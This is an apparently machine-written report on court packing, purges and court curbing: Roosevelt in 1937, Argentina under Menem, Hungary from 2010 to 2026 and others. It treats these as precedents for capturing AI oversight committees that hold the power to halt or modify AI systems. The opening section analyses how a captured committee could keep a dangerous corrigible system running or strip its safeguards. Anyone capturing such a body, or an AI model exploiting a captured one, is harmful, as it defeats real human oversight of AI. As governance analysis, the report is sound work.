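# Court packing and judicial purges as precedents for capturing the power to stop AI systems

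## Court packing and the power to stop an AI system

Court packing means changing who sits on a court, outside the normal course of appointments, in a way that creates a new majority or alters the strength of the old one. Americans associate the term with President Franklin Roosevelt's failed 1937 plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. Governments elsewhere have sought the same result by lowering retirement ages, leaving vacancies open or dismissing judges. Removing several sitting judges for their loyalties or rulings is usually called a purge, whether or not the government replaces them.

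Governments pack and purge courts because courts can stop them from doing something they have already decided to do, as when a constitutional court strikes down a statute. Many other institutions have similar power. A drug regulator can withhold a licence, for example, and a company board can decline to approve a sale. This report uses *veto body* to mean a court, board, committee or agency whose refusal stops someone else's decision from taking effect. Such a body is vulnerable because somebody has to choose its members. If the people it checks can choose them at will, a refusal lasts only until the next round of appointments. A veto body is *captured* when it will no longer refuse what those people want, even if it keeps all its legal powers.

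A court that often agrees with politicians is not necessarily captured. In *Judicial Independence and Court-Curbing*, a paper for American state appellate judges, Versteeg (2026) points out that even the most independent courts follow public opinion to some extent, and that legislatures often overturn rulings by constitutional amendment without anyone calling the judges captive. She asks whether judges can constrain politicians when it matters most without suffering retaliation. She would also study this in one system over time rather than compare countries, because a change that follows an unwelcome ruling is more informative than a country's general level of deference.

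### Who holds the switch

AI developers have started to set up their own veto bodies, such as the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board, which can halt model releases. Such a body holds *correction authority*, the recognised power to halt, delay, withdraw or change an AI system against the wishes of those who run it.

Much of the discussion of stopping AI concerns the machine. Developers want systems that let people shut them down or modify them, a property researchers call corrigibility. In September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's published rules for its models already contained a similar requirement. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) calls this the right rule for the machine but says it leaves open who holds the switch and who decides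 to use it. The paper distinguishes technical control (whether anyone can in fact monitor, constrain or stop the system) from institutional control (whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should stop).

A perfectly corrigible AI system accepts correction from whoever holds the recognised authority. If that authority is an oversight committee, a chief executive who replaces its members and controls the new ones also controls how the system is corrected. A captured committee can let a dangerous system keep running. It can also order changes to the system, which will accept the removal of a safeguard as readily as the addition of one. Therefore, the more reliably the system obeys, the more valuable control of the committee becomes. Developers could try to build a system that checks its overseers' credentials before complying, but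 that would give the system a say in who may correct it, and corrigibility was meant in large part to prevent that.

So the security of the arrangement depends on who controls appointments, dismissals and money. Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking "who can fire the supervisor, and who pays the pension". Constitutional lawyers have long asked the same about judges, and they know of many cases in which the judges turned out not to be independent.

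### What counts as packing

In American usage, court packing long meant little more than adding seats to a court. The legal scholars Kosař and Šipulová (2023) found this too narrow and, in *Comparative court-packing*, drew on cases from around the world to develop a broader definition. They define court packing as an irregular change in the membership of an existing court, brought about by someone with a role in choosing judges rather than by chance, that creates a new majority or weakens or strengthens the current one.

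In 1990 President Carlos Menem of Argentina enlarged the Supreme Court from five judges to nine, which gave him four seats to fill at once. The court ruled in his favour so regularly that Argentines called its majority the *mayoría automática menemista*, the automatic Menemist majority. According to an opinion article in the Buenos Aires Times (2025), Menem appointed ten judges to the court before the constitutional reform of 1994. One was an occasional tennis partner of his, and only one of the ten had no apparent Peronist or right-wing links.

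On this definition, Donald Trump's appointment of Brett Kavanaugh to the United States Supreme Court was not packing. The appointment gave Trump a swing vote, and many people hated it, but it was regular because Justice Anthony Kennedy had resigned and the Constitution gives the president the power to nominate a successor when a seat falls vacant.

Irregularity is the hardest of the five to apply. Kosař and Šipulová define it as a departure from past constitutional norms, including unwritten conventions, and people can disagree about what those conventions are. In Argentina, Juan Perón cut the Supreme Court from eight judges to five in 1950, Arturo Frondizi raised it to seven in 1958, and Juan Carlos Onganía took it back to five after the coup of 1966. By 1990 one could have argued that resizing the court was the Argentine norm and that Menem was following it. Kosař and Šipulová answer that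 cyclical packing still counts as packing, because each round departs from the constitutional norm in force. That seems right, since otherwise a government could make the practice regular by repeating it. But they concede that some cases are unclear and depend on a country's law, history and political culture.

The other elements of the definition are easier to apply. A run of natural deaths on the bench may give a president a majority, but that is not court packing because nobody brought it about. The State Court that Czechoslovakia's Communist government ran for show trials from 1948 to 1952 served a similar purpose, but it falls outside the definition because it was a new institution. The European Union's General Court grew from 28 judges to 54, which was not packing either. The increase took several years, and by the end the people behind the reform had left office and could not benefit.

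Two points about court packing apply equally to boards and committees. First, a government can pack a court without changing the majority of the whole bench. Many courts decide cases in panels or chambers, and a government may only need to control the chamber that hears election disputes or disciplines judges. Second, an irregular change in the majority counts as packing whatever the government's motive, and whether or not the government captures the court as a result. A law that lowers the retirement age for genuine budgetary reasons is still packing if it irregularly produces a new majority, and the court has still been packed if a new appointee later votes against the government.

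### Expanding, emptying and swapping

Kosař and Šipulová sort the techniques into three strategies. *Expanding* adds seats and fills them with allies, as Menem did. They call it the most common strategy in democracies and dictatorships alike, perhaps because it looks compatible with the rule of law. No judge loses a job, though the old majority has less weight. Supporters can usually offer an innocent explanation too. In 2016 Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five members to seven, and Georgia enlarged its own from seven to nine. According to Versteeg, Republicans in both states cited the caseload of a growing population, while Democrats called it packing and Arizona's chief justice objected. Both legislatures could act by ordinary statute because neither state constitution fixed the exact number of judges. A bill to expand Arizona's court had failed in 2011, and a nearly identical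 one failed in 2015, but supporters could keep trying until one passed.

*Emptying* reduces the number of sitting members. Laws that abolish seats are rare, and nearly all of them reverse an earlier expansion. Argentina returned to five judges in 2006, and Brazil cut its highest court from sixteen to eleven after a military government had enlarged it. A less visible method is to block appointments. *Comparative Court-Packing* (Kosař and Šipulová 2022, the working-paper version of their article) describes a case in Slovakia in 2019. Parliament failed to send President Andrej Kiska the required list of eighteen candidates for the Constitutional Court, he refused to choose from a shorter one, and for a while the court had to work with four judges out of thirteen. When two institutions share the appointment process, either one can leave seats empty and blame the other.

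The effect of emptying a body of its members depends on the *default rule*, which determines what happens if the body does not decide. If a government may act until a court objects, a court that cannot sit is almost as useful to it as a friendly one, but if the government needs the court's approval first, it cannot act.

*Swapping* replaces sitting members with allies and leaves the size of the body unchanged. In May 2021 El Salvador's Legislative Assembly, controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party, removed five judges of the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber on its first day in office. A more discreet method was used in Bangladesh in 1977, when an ordinance lowered the judges' retirement age from 65 to 62 and several of them immediately lost their seats. Such a rule names no one, but a ruler who knows the judges' ages can use it to target particular judges.

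Some swaps happen through resignation, which rules against dismissal do not prevent. In 1965 Justice Arthur Goldberg left the United States Supreme Court to become ambassador to the United Nations, and President Lyndon Johnson gave the seat to his close friend Abe Fortas. Kosař and Šipulová classify this as a golden parachute and say the only safeguard against it is the integrity of the judge who receives the offer. President Melgarejo of Bolivia instead stopped paying the Supreme Court's salaries for so long that every member except the chief justice resigned.

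### Packing and other court curbing

Court packing and purges are forms of *court curbing*, which covers any measure that weakens a court. Many such measures leave the court's membership unchanged. A legislature can remove the court's jurisdiction over a class of cases. It can cut the court's budget, as North Carolina's legislature did when it halved the chief justice's administrative funds in a year of overall surplus. It can also raise the quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part for a decision to be valid, or require a supermajority of judges to strike down a law.

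Governments can also combine these measures with packing, since a higher quorum hampers a court with nine vacancies far more than a full one. The distinction still matters because a court without jurisdiction or money is visibly weak, while a packed court can keep issuing judgments with its full authority, now on the government's side. Kosař and Šipulová give this as one reason why packing tempts leaders more than other forms of curbing. They add that it works immediately, attracts less notice, and is hard to undo, since the rules that protect judicial independence also protect the new judges. *Understanding court-packing strategies*, a related conference abstract by Kosař and Šipulová, also describes packing as cheaper than a blunt institutional attack.

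Judges have few means of defence once a determined majority moves against them. They can declare the measure unlawful, but as Versteeg notes, such a ruling is effective only if the politicians it constrains obey it. She thinks judges may protect the court better by building its value to the wider political system beforehand.

Not every change of membership is an abuse. Few people objected when the new democracies of central and eastern Europe removed judges who had served the communist regimes, and scholars complained more often that the purges had not gone far enough. Governments also defend packing as a cure for corruption, a response to earlier packing, or a way to rebalance an unrepresentative court or speed up its work. Kosař and Šipulová accept that such aims can be legitimate, but ask separately whether the government carried out the change legitimately, for instance in proportion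 to the problem or with support from several parties. A veto body whose members could never be removed would also have problems. For a body that can stop an AI system, it is difficult to make negligent members removable without letting the people who want the system to run decide who counts as negligent.

### The evidence and its limits

National cases, such as Roosevelt's plan, Hungary from 2010 to 2026, Poland after 2015 and Venezuela's court law of 2004, show how veto bodies fall, including the order of events and which rule gave way first. But these are the notorious cases, which makes them a poor sample. Kosař and Šipulová's table covers dozens of countries and includes failed attempts, but they chose the cases for variety, so it can't be used to calculate a success rate. Researchers also count cases across countries to estimate such rates, but the totals depend on how they define court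 packing. Counting only added seats, for example, leaves out Slovakia and El Salvador.

Studies of public opinion measure how voters react when a government attacks a court. Voters may not react the same way to an attack on a corporate safety committee, because they are less likely to have heard of it than of their supreme court. Voting models show exactly how many seats it takes to change a majority, but they assume that members vote as their appointers hope, and appointees do not always do so.

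The evidence is thinner for AI bodies. Charters, bylaws and trust agreements are the best source on which tactics the rules permit, because they state who may appoint and remove whom, but they cannot show that the power to stop a system works. A stop authority that nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Cases where a company's overseers tried to use their powers come closer to a test, but there have been few, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from people on one side or the other.

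## Roosevelt's failed plan of 1937

In February 1937 President Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress for the power to add up to six justices to the United States Supreme Court, and in July the Senate killed the bill. By then the Court had begun to uphold his laws, and over the next four years he filled most of its seats without special legislation. Historians still disagree about how completely the plan failed, because that depends on whether the threat changed how the justices voted.

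### The conflict and the formula

Roosevelt took office during the Depression with a programme of economic laws called the New Deal. Four of the nine justices (Willis Van Devanter, James McReynolds, George Sutherland and Pierce Butler) were firm conservatives whom the press called the Four Horsemen. Louis Brandeis, Benjamin Cardozo and Harlan Stone were the liberals. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes and Justice Owen Roberts sat between the two groups. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed with the Supreme Court*, Roberts began siding with the conservatives in the spring of 1935, and during the next year the Court struck down more significant acts of Congress than at any other time in its history.

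The Court unanimously struck down Roosevelt's plan for industrial recovery in a case about a kosher poultry business in Brooklyn. But the Constitutional Rights Foundation notes that other rulings were 5–4, so one justice's vote decided whether laws affecting millions of people would stand. In 1936 the Court also overturned New York's minimum wage for women, which suggested that the states could not act either.

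Roosevelt could not change the Court by ordinary means because no seat became vacant in his first term. He won re-election by a landslide in November 1936, and Democrats held more than three-quarters of the Senate. On 5 February 1937 he sent Congress his bill.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937), sets out the formula for adding judges. The president was to appoint an additional judge to a federal court whenever a sitting judge had reached 70, had served at least ten years, and had not resigned or retired within six months of meeting both conditions. The bill allowed at most 50 new judges in total and capped the Supreme Court at fifteen. Six of the nine justices were over 70. If all of them stayed, Roosevelt would appoint six more at once, and the Court would remain at fifteen permanently.

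If an elderly justice left before the president had nominated anyone, the extra seat would disappear, but the president would fill the justice's old seat in the ordinary way. Roosevelt therefore stood to make six appointments, adding a justice for each of the six who stayed and replacing each who left. The rule applied even to Brandeis, a liberal and the oldest justice.

### From February to July

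In his message to Congress, Roosevelt presented the bill mainly as a remedy for court delays. He argued that too few judges were handling too many cases, and that poorer litigants were giving up valuable rights because they could not afford to wait. He complained that the Supreme Court had agreed to hear only 108 of 803 applications from private litigants in the previous fiscal year. He also argued that older judges tended to stop inquiring into changed conditions, so the courts needed a steady supply of younger ones.

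Hughes answered in a letter to the committee that the Court always took a case if four of the nine justices voted to hear it, and often did so when only two or three strongly favored hearing it. The committee found no evidence that the Court was turning away cases it ought to have heard. It added that hearing another 695 cases would hardly have shortened anyone's litigation and would have helped wealthy litigants wear down poor ones.

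In an address to the nation on 9 March, Roosevelt changed his argument. He accused the Court's majority of judging the wisdom of laws rather than their validity, and called for action to "save the Constitution from the Court and the Court from itself". At about this time Gallup found 47% of Americans in favour of the plan and 53% against. Seventy per cent of Democrats supported it and 92% of Republicans opposed it. In a separate sample, 77% of lawyers opposed it.

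Then the Court began to rule as Roosevelt wanted. On 29 March, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, it upheld Washington State's minimum wage for women five to four, with Roberts in the majority. In April it upheld the Wagner Act, which protected trade unions, and on 24 May it upheld the Social Security Act. Van Devanter announced in May that he would retire, which gave Roosevelt his first vacancy. The Auckland Star's *Court Reforms* (1937) reported that Roosevelt modified his proposals that month, when the committee turned against them.

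The committee had split 10–8, and its report of 14 June called the bill a "needless, futile, and utterly dangerous abandonment of constitutional principle". The Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson of Arkansas, was still steering the bill when he died suddenly in July. According to the farming newspaper Farm and Dairy, Roosevelt then recognised that the position was hopeless. On 22 July the Senate voted 70–20 to send the bill back to committee, and it never came out.

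### Why a president with a large majority lost

Roosevelt's own party cast most of the 70 votes against him, and seven of the ten senators who signed the adverse report were Democrats. They had several reasons to desert him, but everything happened within six months, so it is hard to say how much each one mattered.

The efficiency argument was easily disproved. The Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the number of new judges depended on the age of the sitting judges, not on the number of cases waiting. Only ten judges over 70 sat in the country's 84 district courts, where ordinary federal cases began. The courts with the oldest judges had the best records for getting through their work. The bill would not reliably have produced younger judges either. A president could have nominated a man one month short of 70 with no judicial experience, and the formula would not have applied to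 him until he was almost 80.

The most damaging evidence against the plan's stated purpose was the clause that cancelled an extra seat if the older judge left. If the government had needed more judges to clear a backlog, it would not have withdrawn the seat when one of them retired. The committee found three invitations for the older justices to leave: the clause itself, a sentence in Roosevelt's message, and testimony by the attorney general, who told the senators that the Court could avoid six additions "by resigning". When Roosevelt gave his real reason in a March speech, the committee treated the speech as an admission that the plan's aim had not been to speed up the courts or bring in younger judges.

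Roosevelt's weak pretext gave reluctant Democrats a respectable reason to oppose a popular president. They could attack the bill as badly designed and dishonestly presented without defending what the Court had done to the New Deal. A weak pretext does not always defeat a plan, however, as the caseload argument in Arizona and Georgia shows.

The committee also warned workers who wanted a Court that would uphold minimum wages that another administration could use the same procedure "to lengthen hours and to decrease wages", and it gave farmers a similar warning. This argument works on members of a majority who expect to lose power one day, and the Democrats of 1937 had been out of power for twelve years before Roosevelt. It would be less persuasive to a party that expected to govern indefinitely.

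The committee's claim that the bill was without precedent is less convincing. Congress had changed the size of the Court seven times, and the committee's report goes through all seven to show that none was an attempt to control the Court's decisions. That seems fair for the enlargements of 1807, 1837 and 1863, which followed the country's expansion westward. But in 1866 Congress barred new appointments until the Court had shrunk from ten members to seven, and the committee conceded that the likely motive was to keep President Andrew Johnson's nominees off it. The committee distinguished this emptying of the Court from Roosevelt's plan on the ground that it had stopped a president from influencing the Court. The senators were defending a convention, since the Constitution left the size of the Court to Congress. They probably strengthened that convention by saying so loudly that nobody had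 ever broken it.

Van Devanter's retirement also exposed a practical flaw in the formula, which made the size of the Court depend on when its oldest justices chose to retire. With one fewer justice over 70, the maximum fell from fifteen to fourteen, and another such retirement would have lowered it to thirteen. The committee observed that fourteen justices could split 7–7, which would leave the lower court's decision standing.

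More important, Van Devanter's retirement and the new rulings left Roosevelt with much less to complain about. A History Cooperative account calls the Court's reversal "self-salvation by self-reversal" and says it drained support for the bill in Congress and among the public. It adds that Roosevelt's opponents had planned the retirement as part of their campaign. The legal scholar Friedman similarly argues that Congress rejected the plan only after the Court had signalled that it would give in, and he sees in this a tacit bargain in which the public let the justices keep their powers.

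Polls offer a way to check this account. In *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, Caldeira (1987) used 18 national Gallup polls about the plan, taken roughly weekly between 3 February and 10 June 1937. He related changes in support to the justices' actions and the mass media, and found that both had a crucial influence on opinion. The Court was therefore able to affect its own public standing during the fight, through its rulings and Van Devanter's resignation.

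Eighteen poll readings are not many, and the events came close together, so a fall in support during May could reflect the Social Security ruling, the retirement, the committee's vote or the newspapers' treatment of all three. The size of the shift in opinion is also somewhat uncertain. Friedman says that opinion turned squarely against the plan, but Gallup's summary describes Americans as closely divided until the plan became moot. Both can be partly right, because a small loss mattered when support had started below half. Roosevelt never had as much public support for this bill as he had in the election. Many people who had voted for him and approved of his laws did not want him to change the Court.

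Of the causes of the plan's failure, Robinson's death is the easiest to exaggerate. A skilled majority leader might have rescued some compromise. Senator Carl Hatch, who signed the adverse report, wrote separately that with proper amendments the bill could become a constructive plan for gradually renewing the courts, so long as nobody could use it to change or control judicial opinions. Such a compromise would have removed Roosevelt's only reason for wanting the bill.

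### Did the threat change the Court?

In the popular account, Roberts changed sides to save the Court from packing, a "switch in time that saved nine". If that is right, a government can capture a veto body by credibly threatening it, without passing a law. The account is true only if Roberts's votes changed and the threat caused the change.

Ho and Quinn (2010), in *Did a Switch in Time Save Nine?*, tested whether his votes changed. They collected every divided decision from February 1932, when Cardozo joined the Court, to June 1941. This gave them 334 cases and 2,813 individual votes. They then placed the justices along a single line, so that those who often voted together stood close to one another. Their model gives the probability that justice *j* votes with the majority in case *k* as

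Φ(−αₖ + βₖθⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the justice's position on the line, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. The term αₖ allows for how much dissent the case attracted. The term βₖ measures how closely the vote followed the usual division between liberals and conservatives. Its sign shows which side won, so the researchers did not have to decide which outcomes were liberal. In a murder appeal that split the justices in an unusual way, βₖ was close to zero, so the case gave almost no information about their positions. A ruling on milk prices that divided them along familiar lines gave much more.

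Ho and Quinn estimated separate positions for Roberts before *Parrish* and from *Parrish* onwards. Before, he stood between Hughes and Van Devanter. Afterwards he was statistically indistinguishable from Brandeis, and the estimated probability that he had not moved to the left was close to zero. The same jump appears in the raw figures for each term, which give the share of divided cases in which Roberts voted with all three liberals or with all four conservatives. The Court's terms begin in the autumn, so *Parrish* belongs to the 1936 term.

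| Term | Divided cases | With all three liberals | With all four conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 (from February 1932) | 12 | 75% | 25% |
| 1932 | 29 | 48% | 41% |
| 1933 | 27 | 37% | 52% |
| 1934 | 22 | 23% | 64% |
| 1935 | 28 | 18% | 68% |
| 1936 | 33 | 73% | 18% |

Roberts had been drifting towards the conservatives for years, and then he abruptly moved back to the left. Ho and Quinn also checked whether they had found this break only because they were looking for one. They tried each of 61 earlier cases as the dividing point. When they repeated the exercise without the 1936 term, the leftward shift vanished.

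The timing does not fit well with the popular story that Roosevelt's plan made the Court change course. The sharpest change came at the beginning of the 1936 term, soon after his re-election and before he had announced any plan. The justices voted privately on *Parrish* on 19 December 1936 and split 4–4, with Stone away ill and expected to supply the fifth vote for the minimum wage. Roosevelt announced his plan seven weeks later. The justices then held the decision back until 29 March 1937 to avoid seeming to give in to him, but the delay has made it look as if they did.

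So the bill cannot have caused Roberts's vote in *Parrish*. Ho and Quinn think the pattern fits the election better, though they note that they measured whether he shifted, not why. With members of Congress already proposing measures against the courts, the landslide may have frightened a justice who had never heard of this bill. It may also have persuaded him that the public had decided.

The legal historian Barry Cushman rejects the idea that politics drove the change. As Ho and Quinn summarise his earlier work, he places the turning point in 1934, when Roberts wrote the opinion in *Nebbia v. New York* upholding the state's control of milk prices. A judge who accepts that a state may set the price of milk has given up much of the objection to a minimum wage. On this view, the doctrine developed gradually, and the government began to win because it brought better cases under better laws.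 Cushman also doubts that the threat was serious, since the plan met fierce resistance in Congress and among the public well before the Court announced *Parrish*. *Inside the 'Constitutional Revolution' of 1937* (Cushman 2017) re-examines the rulings on the minimum wage, trade unions and social security using the docket books in which the justices recorded their private votes.

The Senate committee's own report supports this. The Court had unanimously struck down a farm mortgage law, Congress rewrote it, and the same Court upheld the new version. Tushnet, in *The Hughes Court*, likewise finds no sharp revolution in 1937. He argues that nearly all the justices, even the most conservative, had accepted the broad premises of active government, and that this view gained ground throughout the decade.

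Ho and Quinn's figures do not fit well with the view that Roberts himself changed purely gradually. From 1932 to 1935 he was moving away from the liberals, and he voted against New York's minimum wage two years after *Nebbia*. Better advocacy does not explain the timing well either. Stanley Reed became the government's chief advocate before the Court in March 1935, but Roberts did not shift in the cases that followed. An account in which better laws and arguments won him over would also have to explain why he seems to have moved back to the right after 1937. This later move is less certain, because Roosevelt appointed five new justices in quick succession, which left the model few fixed points to measure Roberts against.

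The two sides are partly measuring different things. Ho and Quinn's method shows where justices stand relative to one another, so it would not detect all nine slowly coming to accept more regulation. The law could have changed gradually, as Tushnet argues, even if the one vote that decided close cases changed suddenly. The Court issued the Wagner Act and Social Security rulings after Roosevelt had announced the plan, so the December vote in *Parrish* does not show that the plan had no influence on them. Cushman's doubts about the seriousness of the threat seem overdone here, because nobody on the Court could have been sure in April that a bill with 47% support and a huge Democratic majority in the Senate would fail.

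The popular claim is therefore too strong. Political pressure probably helped to change one pivotal justice's votes, but that pressure came from the 1936 election as much as from the bill, and the change does not seem to have lasted. Anyone relying on a threat to control a body with veto power would have to maintain the threat.

### Waiting for vacancies

The lasting change came from appointments. Roosevelt gave Van Devanter's seat to Hugo Black, a firm supporter of the New Deal, and replaced Sutherland with Reed after Sutherland left in January 1938. The legal scholar Vladeck, in *42. The Switch in Time That Saved Nine*, counts a solid 7–2 majority sympathetic to the New Deal by the end of the term that began in October 1937. He also notes that by July 1941 every justice but Roberts owed his position to Roosevelt. One of them, Stone, was already on the Court when Roosevelt made him chief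 justice. Roosevelt had put the other seven on the Court, and they were all still there at the end of the year. Roberts had become the Court's most conservative member without having to change his views much.

Each of these appointments was regular, so none was court packing. The Senate committee had recommended this approach, writing that even if every charge against the conservative justices were true, it would be better to wait for an "orderly but inevitable change of personnel". If Roosevelt had chosen to wait in February 1937, he might have had his majority within a year and kept his party together.

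Roosevelt could not have known in 1937 when a vacancy would come. He had waited four years without one, and the older justices could stay for life. The fight over his bill may have produced the vacancy that ended it, if Van Devanter's friends did time his departure to defeat the bill. Congress had also made leaving more attractive. Van Devanter retired after it restored full pensions for retired justices, a measure Roosevelt had endorsed in the same message that proposed the new seats. The pensions were open to every justice old enough to retire, not only to Van Devanter, but they show that a government can hasten ordinary vacancies without dismissing anyone or adding a seat.

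A patient president gets allies on the bench this way with almost no public fight, because there is no single act for opponents to resist. But he has to stay in office long enough. Roosevelt won four elections, and if he had left after his first term, he would have appointed nobody. The committee suggested a constitutional amendment giving judges fixed terms or a compulsory retirement age, which would have made vacancies more predictable. But unless the terms were long and staggered, a president who kept winning elections could still have chosen most of the Court.

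## Hungary from 2010 to 2026

Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary used both of Roosevelt's methods. It added seats to the Constitutional Court, as he had proposed in 1937, and then stayed in office long enough to fill all the others. Orbán's party could also rewrite the constitution without anyone else's votes, which Roosevelt could not do. In 2026 a new government with the same power began to undo Orbán's changes, partly by the same methods.

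### A constitution that one party could change

Hungary's parliament has a single chamber, and two-thirds of its members can amend the constitution without a referendum. In April 2010 Orbán's party, Fidesz, together with a small Christian Democratic ally, won a little over half the vote and slightly more than two-thirds of the seats. The Constitutional Court then had eleven seats. It could strike down any statute, and any citizen could ask it to. *Court-packing accomplished* (Szente 2023) describes the court as once among the most activist constitutional courts in Europe.

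Electing a constitutional judge also took two-thirds of parliament, which protected the opposition only as long as no party held that many seats alone. The candidates were nominated by a committee in which every parliamentary party had an equal voice, so the parties usually had to compromise, as Népszava's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026) explains. Fidesz changed this nomination rule first, in the summer of 2010, by giving each party a share of the committee that matched its share of parliament. It could then nominate and elect judges on its own, and it filled two vacancies that July.

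Parliament next limited the Court's jurisdiction. In October 2010 the judges struck down a retroactive 98% tax on large severance payments to public employees. Within weeks, parliament passed the tax again and amended the constitution so that the Court could no longer test budget and tax laws against most constitutional rights. The judges got around this limit in May 2011 by annulling the retroactive part of the tax again on the ground of human dignity, one of the few rights they could still apply to such laws.

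In June 2011, Fidesz amended the old constitution to enlarge the Court from eleven judges to fifteen. The new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, already provided for fifteen, but the amendment brought the enlargement forward. Some accounts instead date the change to April 2011, when parliament adopted the Fundamental Law, or to 1 January 2012, when it took effect. Parliament elected five judges in the summer of 2011, four for the new seats and one for a vacancy. They took office on 1 September 2011, with terms of twelve years instead of nine. The Fundamental Law also ended the right of any citizen to challenge a statute, and parliament, instead of the judges, now chose the Court's president.

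Fidesz had now chosen seven of the fifteen judges. It took three years from the election to gain a majority, in the spring of 2013, and six to fill every seat, after the last judges from before 2010 left in 2016. Until Fidesz had a majority, the Court could still rule against the government. In December 2012, for example, it annulled part of a set of provisions that parliament had attached to the Fundamental Law. The following March, Fidesz wrote much of the annulled material into the Fundamental Law itself, through an amendment that also barred the Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments.

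Fidesz also abolished the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges in 2013. According to Zoltai's *Alkotmánybíróság* (2026), it did this so that five judges elected after 2010 could stay. In *Court-Unpacking*, Kosař and Šipulová use the term court-hoarding for measures that artificially prolong the life of a packed court, such as a higher retirement age.

### Sending judges home at 62

Fidesz had moved the age limit in the opposite direction for the ordinary courts, cutting judges' retirement age from 70 to 62 from January 2012. Judges who had already turned 62 had to leave by the end of June, and those who turned 62 during the year by the end of December. About one in ten judges lost their posts. Older judges held many of the senior positions, so the departures disproportionately affected the courts' leadership. Poland's governing party later tried a similar law on that country's Supreme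 Court.

The Constitutional Court narrowly struck the rule down in July 2012, two weeks after the first group had left. The president of the republic had dismissed those judges by individual orders, which the ruling did not cancel, so each judge had to sue separately.

The European Commission meanwhile took Hungary to the EU Court of Justice, which ruled on 6 November 2012 in case C-286/12, *Commission v Hungary*. The case rested on a directive against age discrimination at work, so the court considered whether Hungary had treated people of 62 unfairly and did not decide whether it had attacked judicial independence. Hungary gave two aims for the law: a uniform retirement age across public service, and a better balance of ages on the bench. The court accepted that both aims could be legitimate but found that the law did not serve them properly. Judges had lost up to eight years of their careers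 at a few months' notice, while Hungary was planning to raise the general pension age from 62 to 65 over eight years. Replacing eight years' worth of older judges in one year would also bring in many younger people at once and few afterwards, so the law was poorly suited to keeping the ages balanced.

Hungary complied in 2013 by phasing in a new retirement age of 65 over ten years. The dismissed judges could ask for their posts back or take compensation, and most took the money. By then new judges had filled their posts, and a former court president could return to that position only if it was vacant. Kosař and Šipulová point out that a retirement-age purge can be reversed only for a very short time, because the judges soon reach the age at which they would have retired anyway. The government lost the case but kept most of the new appointments, including those to senior positions. Because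 the ruling was based on employment law, it could compensate the dismissed judges without restoring the old composition of the courts.

The president of the Supreme Court, András Baka, had criticised the new retirement age and other plans for the judiciary, including in a speech to parliament in November 2011. The Fundamental Law renamed the Supreme Court the Kúria, and parliament used the change to end Baka's term on 1 January 2012 instead of in June 2015. Parliament also required the Kúria's president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary, and Baka's 17 years as a judge of the European Court of Human Rights did not count towards this.

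He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, where he had once been a judge. In June 2016 its Grand Chamber ruled in *Baka v. Hungary*, by fifteen votes to two, that Hungary had violated his right of access to a court, because parliament had ended his term through a constitutional provision that no Hungarian judge could review. By the same margin it found a violation of his freedom of expression. It reasoned that the sequence of events suggested he had lost the presidency for his criticism, that the government had not shown another convincing reason, and that his removal would probably discourage other judges from speaking out. Baka received compensation, but his original term had expired a year earlier and his successor was still in office.

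### How the captured court ruled

Szente studied how the rulings of Hungary's Constitutional Court changed after Fidesz packed it. He found that the judges used several methods to uphold the government's will while keeping up "a semblance of independence", and he concluded that political influence over the Court was complete.

An earlier study by three Hungarian civil-rights organisations, including the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, compared politically important cases from before and after Fidesz appointees gained their majority in 2013. The Court usually ruled against the government's interests before then and in their favour afterwards. The organisations were critics of the government and chose a small number of cases. The constitution was also changing in those years, so some laws that would have failed under the old text were valid under the new one regardless of who sat on the Court.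 But the shift in rulings coincided closely with the change in membership.

A court can help a government without issuing an obviously partisan judgment. In November 2016 Fidesz, which had lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections, failed to pass an amendment protecting Hungary's "constitutional identity" against the European Union's plan to relocate asylum seekers. A few weeks later the Court answered a question the ombudsman had submitted about a year before, and held that it could protect constitutional identity by interpreting the existing text, which gave the government much of what it had sought from the amendment.

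In the other case, the judges helped by waiting. In April 2017 parliament passed a law that threatened the Central European University in Budapest, and opposition members challenged it at once. The Court had not ruled by June 2018, when it suspended the case until the EU Court of Justice had decided a parallel one. The EU Court ruled against Hungary in October 2020, after the university had moved most of its teaching to Vienna. Waiting helped because a Hungarian statute stays in force until the Court annuls it. Waiting for a higher court is also respectable, so it is hard to prove that the judges delayed for political reasons.

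### The reversal of 2026

On 12 April 2026 the Tisza party, led by the former Fidesz member Péter Magyar, ended Orbán's sixteen years in power. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, notes that Tisza won 70% of the seats with 54% of the vote, almost exactly what Fidesz had won with the same share in 2022. Magyar called on the constitutional judges to resign, but none did.

Tisza then used its majority to pass the Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law. The vote on 13 July was 139 to 6, with Fidesz boycotting it (Šaravanja 2026, *Mađarski parlament potvrdio suca Ustavnog suda, Fidesz najavio nove pravne bitke*). The amendment immediately ended the term of the president of the republic, Tamás Sulyok, who had earlier presided over the Constitutional Court. It brought back the age limit of 70 for constitutional judges and cut new judges' terms from twelve years to nine. It also strengthened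 the Court by restoring its full power to review tax and budget laws and letting the judges elect their own president again. Sulyok objected to the amendment but signed it.

Csaba Hende, a former defence minister under Orbán, was the first judge removed. The amendment's provision that removed him did not mention the Court. It bars anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again, and an existing law ends a constitutional judge's term if he can no longer stand for parliament. Hende had been a member of parliament for about 20 years, according to taz's *Verfassungsreform in Ungarn*. On 27 July parliament gave his seat on the Court to Pál Sonnevend, a law professor.

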